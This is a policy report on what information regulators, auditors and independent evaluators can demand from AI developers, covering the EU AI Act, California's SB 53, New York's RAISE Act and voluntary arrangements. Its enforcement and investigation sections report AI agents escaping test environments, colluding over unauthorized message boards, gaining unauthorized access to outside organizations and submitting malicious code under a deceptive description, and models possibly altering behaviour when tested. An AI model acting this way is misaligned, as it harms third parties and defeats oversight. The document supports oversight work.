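# What information external overseers of AI developers are entitled to demand

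## Who oversees AI developers and what an entitlement to information is

AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. They run the tests, keep the logs and decide what to publish. An external overseer is any outside body that checks a developer, and it has to rely on whatever evidence it can get. A few overseers have a legal power to demand information. As of late 2026, most see only what a developer has agreed to show them, and if the developer declines to show more, they can do little except say so in public.

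### What a developer knows

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks its models posed. One part covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research itself. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and said that AI was greatly speeding up its researchers' work, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to read Anthropic's private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks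 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's check therefore supported the safety claim, but with a thinner margin than the public wording suggested, and nobody could have learned either of these things from the public version.

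Most safety claims have such records behind them, including test results, even the bad ones, and notes on how staff ran the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Other records concern events that an outsider testing the finished model would never see. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, in which autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, itself an evaluator, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether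 its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when they notice something worrying.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns that companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, an overseer needs enough material to work out what the company should have claimed, as well as the documents that support what it did claim.

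### The overseers, and who appoints and pays them

A regulator is a public authority that applies a statute. Legislators create it, governments appoint its leadership, and public money or levies set by law usually fund it. The clearest example for AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Government testing institutes are in a weaker position than regulators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the government staffs and funds it. But it tests models under "voluntary agreements" with the companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models*, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps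 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026); Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. Because it is publicly funded, such an institute doesn't rely on the companies for money, but it still needs them to provide the models.

A company that undergoes a paid audit normally picks the auditor and pays the bill. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, for example, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Companies may shop around for a lenient auditor. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs, and new ways of paying auditors. Demand for auditors will probably grow, since companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent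 external auditors or evaluators.

Independent evaluators try to avoid being paid by the developers they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Nobody appoints METR; it offers its services, and each developer decides whether to give it access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

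The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, whose staff work on the developer's premises and inside its systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in its own pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce embeds. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks.

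Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, records an earlier proposal to copy the New York Federal Reserve, which keeps a team in every major bank in the city. The daily work is similar, but embedded evaluators have less authority, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges objects that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion", which seems correct. The arrangement still has some value, because the public learned of the private estimate only through METR's review, but METR was able to read that estimate because Anthropic chose to share it.

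### Permission and entitlement

METR lacked what lawyers call a claim-right. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that people use the word "right" for several different legal relations. If one party has a claim-right, another party has a matching duty, as when a lender has a right to repayment and the borrower has a duty to repay. A mere permission, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", creates no such duty and means only that the holder does no wrong by acting. A guest invited to look round a house is not trespassing, but the owner need not unlock the study and can end the visit. An entitlement to information is a claim-right, so the holder of the information must hand it over, and someone can enforce that duty.

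People who discuss AI oversight often run together several arrangements that differ on exactly this point.

Public transparency means that a developer publishes information for everyone. Readers get this information free and without negotiation, but it is incomplete. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues, who have no product to protect, accept that many such details are legitimately confidential, and add that only an expert can interpret them. A statute may require a company to publish certain documents, but readers still have no right to the test logs behind them.

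Under access by agreement, the developer shows chosen outsiders more than it shows the public. In Hohfeld's terms, this is a permission, however much the developer shows. Brundage and colleagues find that such access usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

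Those same contracts can also give evaluators real rights. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports of November 2026, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such rights are binding, but only on the developer that signed and only while the contract runs, and an evaluator that wants another contract has reason to hesitate before suing over this one.

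A legally enforceable right to information does not depend on the developer's consent. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, and NTIA cites this duty as a precedent.

A public promise is weaker than a contract. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. The terms that followed in November were narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it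 expects to deepen the relationships over time. Researchers could criticize the gap, but Altman's promise gave them no claim to the wider access.

Transluce's pilot shows that an outside group can have broad access to a developer's information without being entitled to it. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that is unreleased. They can read raw chains of thought, which are the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a large number of transcripts from past training and test runs. Few outsiders have seen as much. But if they find a reference to a file they don't have, they can only ask for it, and in Transluce's words "OpenAI decides whether we get it". They can take a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and they can report it publicly, but they cannot compel anyone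 to produce the file.

The AI Office could run into the reverse problem. If it used its legal powers to demand a developer's test results on deceptive behavior, it would need to know which tests the developer had run and be able to tell whether the model had detected that it was being tested and adjusted its behavior. Without that knowledge, the Office could receive everything it asked for and learn little. It evidently sees the need, because it pays METR for technical assistance in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. For now, the Office has the legal power, but much of the skill is in other organizations.

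### How far an overseer can see

Having a right to look is one matter, and how much of a system comes into view is another. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual vocabulary:

- Black-box access lets an overseer send inputs to a model and study its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as output probabilities or some of the model's activations, the numerical activity within it as it works.
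- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set), and lets the overseer modify it for tests.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

How much information an overseer needs depends on what it is trying to find out. NTIA suggests that inputs and outputs may be enough to check whether an application discriminates unlawfully, but that assessing the damage malicious users could do with an advanced model may require far more. METR's finding about the factor of two depended on outside-the-box access, because METR could not have discovered the private estimate by questioning Claude.

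### Why labor law is a useful comparison

Labor unions, like overseers of AI developers, need information held by the organizations they deal with. To negotiate wages, a union needs the employer's records of what it pays and, at times, what it can afford. Since the 1950s, US labor law has required employers to furnish the relevant information that a union needs for bargaining. Decades of disputes have produced working answers about what counts as relevant and when secrecy excuses a refusal. The comparison is limited because workers choose their union and a statute obliges the employer to deal with it, whereas no one has elected AI evaluators such as METR or Transluce. Labor law can therefore show how a right to information works once someone has it, but not that evaluators deserve one.

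### What an entitlement has to settle

Anyone drafting such a right, in a statute or in a contract, has to answer six questions.

- Who may ask? If the developer approves the individual evaluators, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, it controls part of the answer.
- What may they ask for? A right to test a model does not reach staff interviews or internal messages unless the text includes them.
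- For which purpose? A request about discrimination and a request about loss of control justify different records, so the purpose limits the demand.
- Under what secrecy? Some material could help an attacker or a competitor, and an overseer may have to read it on site or under a nondisclosure agreement.
- With what right to publish? Transluce may examine a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its contract bars it from publishing the results.
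- What happens if the developer refuses? Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026 the usual price is bad publicity. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but rests only "on their goodwill", and that this is not sufficient.

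## What the law lets overseers demand

The European Commission has by far the broadest power of any overseer in Europe or the United States to make AI developers hand over information. American law requires developers to publish some documents and report some accidents, and state attorneys general can investigate suspected lawbreaking.

The Commission's power comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document how it trained and tested the model. The Act treats the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", and companies offering them must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations.

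### What changed on August 2, 2026

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. It spent that year receiving information from companies and holding "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On August 2, 2026, it gained formal powers to request documents, to obtain access to models, to require companies to reduce risks, and to impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that legislators designed these powers to escalate, starting with requests for documents.

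The Office cannot yet demand information about some models. Companies generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, so a company may first have to establish which of its models the Office can ask about.

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. MLex (2026) reports more than 30 recipients worldwide. The questions covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The Office still calls dialogue its preferred first step, but has said that it may use its formal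 powers when dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns.

### Documents and answers

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act obliges a company to keep, and "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess compliance. The additional information is probably more valuable. It could include records of a failed test or an internal incident log, as long as the Commission can connect them to one of the company's duties under the Act.

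The Commission does not need evidence of wrongdoing to request information. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false answer. The company must answer. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel makes a well-supported case, the Commission may also demand information that the panel needs for its work, provided the demand is necessary and proportionate.

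The Commission has to know roughly what information exists before it can specify what it wants. Articles 91 and 92 give it no power to interview a developer's staff or search its offices, although the Digital Services Act gives it both powers over very large online platforms. The Commission therefore depends heavily on what companies report without being asked, and they do not always report. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the incident report the Act required. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it what to ask for.

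### Access to the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two cases. The Office may check a model's compliance when the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model, in particular after the scientific panel raises a formal alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

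For such an evaluation, the Commission may request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. It may also request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase left many details unspecified, and the Commission settled many of them in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules entered into force on August 10, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

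Under these rules the Commission may ask for:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testing it;
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it.

In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access with some outside-the-box access. The company must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also order it to switch off any logging of what the testers do. With such logs, a developer could learn what the regulator looks for and prepare its next model accordingly.

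The access demanded must still be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission has to give reasons for each demand. It would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights if it were only checking whether a company had described its training data properly, but could do so far more easily if it suspected that the model concealed some of its abilities during tests.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or from the scientific panel. The company can submit reasoned objections but has no veto, unlike OpenAI in its pilot with Transluce. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, along with any contract between the expert and any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count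 against METR and Apollo Research, which know the companies' systems well partly because they have worked inside those companies under contract, but the rules do not automatically exclude them.

The Office has few people of its own for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs and that the Commission must now give it political backing, money and technical expertise.

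### What the Commission must keep secret

Articles 91 and 92 contain no exception for trade secrets. The Act protects secrets by placing duties on the people who receive them. Article 78 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities must also request only data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts take on similar duties, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

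Information is harder to keep secret once the Commission moves toward a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence. Under the July rules, the company receives every document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defense.

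These rules matter to evaluators and rival developers, whose papers may be in the file. The Commission can require anyone who claims confidentiality to justify the claim document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each piece of information removed. If they don't, it may treat the material as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the owner a week to object.

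### Fines, including fines for misleading answers

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. To fine a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, withholds access to a model, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", even if the model turns out to be safe. For example, if the Commission had formally asked Anthropic how much AI was speeding up its research, and Anthropic had replied with only the wording of the public report, the Commission could have investigated whether the answer was incomplete.

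Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

Besides fining companies, the Commission can request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. The July rules also allow it to block a model urgently, before it opens proceedings, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who doubts that fines are enough, told MLex that fining is the AI Office's strongest power and that it cannot restrict models from the European market. The legal texts don't support the second claim, but his point that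 a ban in Europe may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet is harder to answer.

### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so by other means. The Code therefore creates no separate offense, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

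Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. They also promise to give evaluators appropriate access and information, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. An API may be enough for some tests, but others may require the model's activations or a version with fewer safeguards. Later proposals have tried to turn this standard into fixed levels of access.

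The developer first decides what access is appropriate, and the AI Office can question that decision afterwards. An evaluator who finds the access inadequate can complain to the Office but has no claim of its own, because the Code is a commitment by developers within a system the Commission enforces.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of these powers concerns accidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

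Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can already obtain information under Articles 91 and 92, so it would gain no new powers to do so by opening proceedings. Opening proceedings would start the formal process that can lead to a fine, and the companies would gain the right to see the file once they received preliminary findings.

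Euronews' report on the inquiry, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), noted a dispute over whether the Act covers these accidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models were unreleased and under test when they escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation built around the moment when a product enters the market. On that view, an accident in a laboratory falls outside the Act even if its effects spread beyond the laboratory.

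Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects this reading. He told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The clause on real-world testing supports his conclusion less than one might expect. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data. When a model breaks out of a closed test and attacks another company, that is not a planned trial.

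The Commission relies on broader arguments. It told Soares that the duties on systemic-risk models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lends this some support, because it excludes a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to build its commercial products might therefore come under the Act if it relied on that model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said that judging case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

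The Commission may be able to avoid the hardest version of this question. Bloomberg's sources said the accidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies also have models on the European market, and the Commission can ask whether the companies' containment and monitoring are good enough for those models.

Whether the Act applies to a test affects what information the Commission can demand, as well as what fines it can impose. A request under Article 91 has to help the Commission assess compliance with the Act, so if the Act does not apply to a test, a developer can argue that the Commission has no right to the logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the requests, but a future recipient with more to lose could refuse on this ground.

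### California's SB 53

California instead requires developers to publish and report certain information even if no one asks for it. Its law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on January 1, 2026, and gives no official a new power to demand the underlying records. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

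These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far third parties were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but they do not have to disclose the test results behind any of these summaries.

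Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The definition covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
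- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face was probably not reportable under this definition because it caused no known injuries or losses on that scale. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in the way the fourth item describes. Signatories of the EU's Code promise to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it injures anyone.

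SB 53 lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer doesn't need approval to redact, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator with a separate legal power to demand the original could still obtain it. The public cannot use California's public records law to read the incident reports, which are exempt from it.

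Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are also violations, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. These employees may be the state's best source for information that a summary leaves out.

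### New York and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's.

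An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. The attorney general will be able to sue companies that fail to report or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will have a specialized supervisor, which California lacks, but the law still relies mainly on documents that the companies write themselves.

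The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress dating from July 2026, gives overseers no rights unless it becomes law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

After the Hugging Face incident, state attorneys general used subpoenas. They can generally demand documents and testimony when investigating a possible breach of state law, such as a misleading claim to consumers about a product's safety. The law doesn't have to mention AI.

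A subpoena is more useful than SB 53 for some purposes because it can cover internal messages and unredacted reports. It can also require employees to answer questions under oath, which Article 91 cannot. The recipient may ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena. If the court upholds it and the company still refuses to comply, it risks punishment for contempt.

A state attorney general's subpoena power is a poor substitute for regular supervision. An attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong and needs a plausible link to a state law. A subpoena also obtains existing evidence, so it is poorly suited to a long program of experiments on a model. Protection for the company's secrets depends on state law and any court order.

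### Federal testing and the White House Accord

Unlike the Commission, the federal government has no general statutory power to inspect advanced models. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for developers that decline.

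Developers may still hesitate to decline. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October 2026 described the result as a licensing system in practice. Such pressure can get the government early access, but it doesn't establish what officials may see or what a company may withhold. The Information reported in November that the administration had refused to release information about the framework, which makes those questions harder to answer.

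The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

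Because the Accord is voluntary, an auditor's access will depend on its contract with the company that pays it. The deadline for hiring an auditor does not entitle the auditor to any particular information. One company could open its internal test logs while another provided only prepared summaries, and both could meet the deadline. The standards due in January could narrow that difference if they set a minimum level of access.

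### Who has an enforceable right

The European Commission has an enforceable right to information about general-purpose models, and experts it appoints can use the access it obtains. State attorneys general have an enforceable right to information when they investigate a possible violation. California's Office of Emergency Services is entitled to the reports SB 53 requires, but it depends on the attorney general to enforce the duty to submit them. CAISI, auditors hired under the Accord, and independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have no right of their own under any of these laws.

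| Regime | Who may ask or receive | For what | Trigger | Secrecy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, answers, and model access up to weights and source code | Check on compliance or systemic risk | Recipients must protect secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators chosen by the developer | "Appropriate" access | Evaluation of a systemic-risk model | Terms agreed with the developer | None of its own |
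| California, SB 53 | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks, summaries, incident reports | Model release, fixed schedule or incident | Developer may redact but must keep the original | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public and a state office | Frameworks, incident reports | Legal duty to publish, or an incident | Developer may redact | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
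| State subpoenas | Attorneys general | Documents and testimony | Possible breach of state law | State law and court orders | Contempt, after a court order |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal government | Models before release | Planned release | Terms not public | None in the order |
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Whatever the contract allows | Company's pledge | Contract | None beyond the contract |

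## What developers have shown evaluators by agreement

Evaluators have seen many of developers' records, even without a legal right to them. The hardest case so far was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without authorization, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to analyze what had happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their findings appeared as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR was unusually open about the terms, which makes this the best-documented example of access that evaluators had no right to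 demand.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13. It told them that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The transcripts supported the claim about July 13, but checking the claim about June 26 was out of scope. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigators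 could not look into either.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behavior?

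On July 28, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation should cover. The first six questions in the agreement closely match questions in that post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR had also wanted investigators to ask whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The agreement left out these questions, which are arguably the most important for preventing the next incident. It also ruled out any judgment on OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem.

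Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI several times supplied more data when they asked.

As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits. The investigators needed the credits to run AI agents, because three people could not read over a thousand transcripts in six days when many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

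The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies, but is not confident that it would have detected them. Using a rival company's model would have removed this conflict, but would have required sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided both problems, if it was good enough for the job.

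OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The one exception, agreed at the outset, was that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

### A model that the investigators could not query

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* as a sign of how little authority auditors have. They write that the investigators lacked even black-box access to the primary model involved in the breach, so they could not query it.

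According to METR's report, about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't access. They could query Sol, but it played only a small part. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted research access to it.

The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not run experiments on it, such as giving it the same task with a clearer warning to see whether it still joined an attack. The seven questions did not require such experiments, so the missing access barely weakened METR's answers. But it did prevent METR from pursuing the question it had wanted to ask about whether the model might behave worse in other circumstances, which would be very hard to answer from transcripts alone.

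OpenAI may have had a good reason to cut off access to the model, given what it had just done. But the case exposes a weakness in the "employee-like access" that developers have since promised to embedded evaluators. If no employee can use a model, neither can an evaluator with the same access. The European Commission's rules address this by letting the Commission ask for more access than employees have if an evaluation requires it.

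### How the investigators found out what was missing

On their first visit, from July 29 to 31, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the final day, the full contents of the board. In their draft afterwards, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

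The evaluators then sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to proceed with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer, and it invited the evaluators back to ask about the existing data.

On the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the evaluators learned that OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. That search could easily miss an agent that had organized others or tried something OpenAI had not yet noticed.

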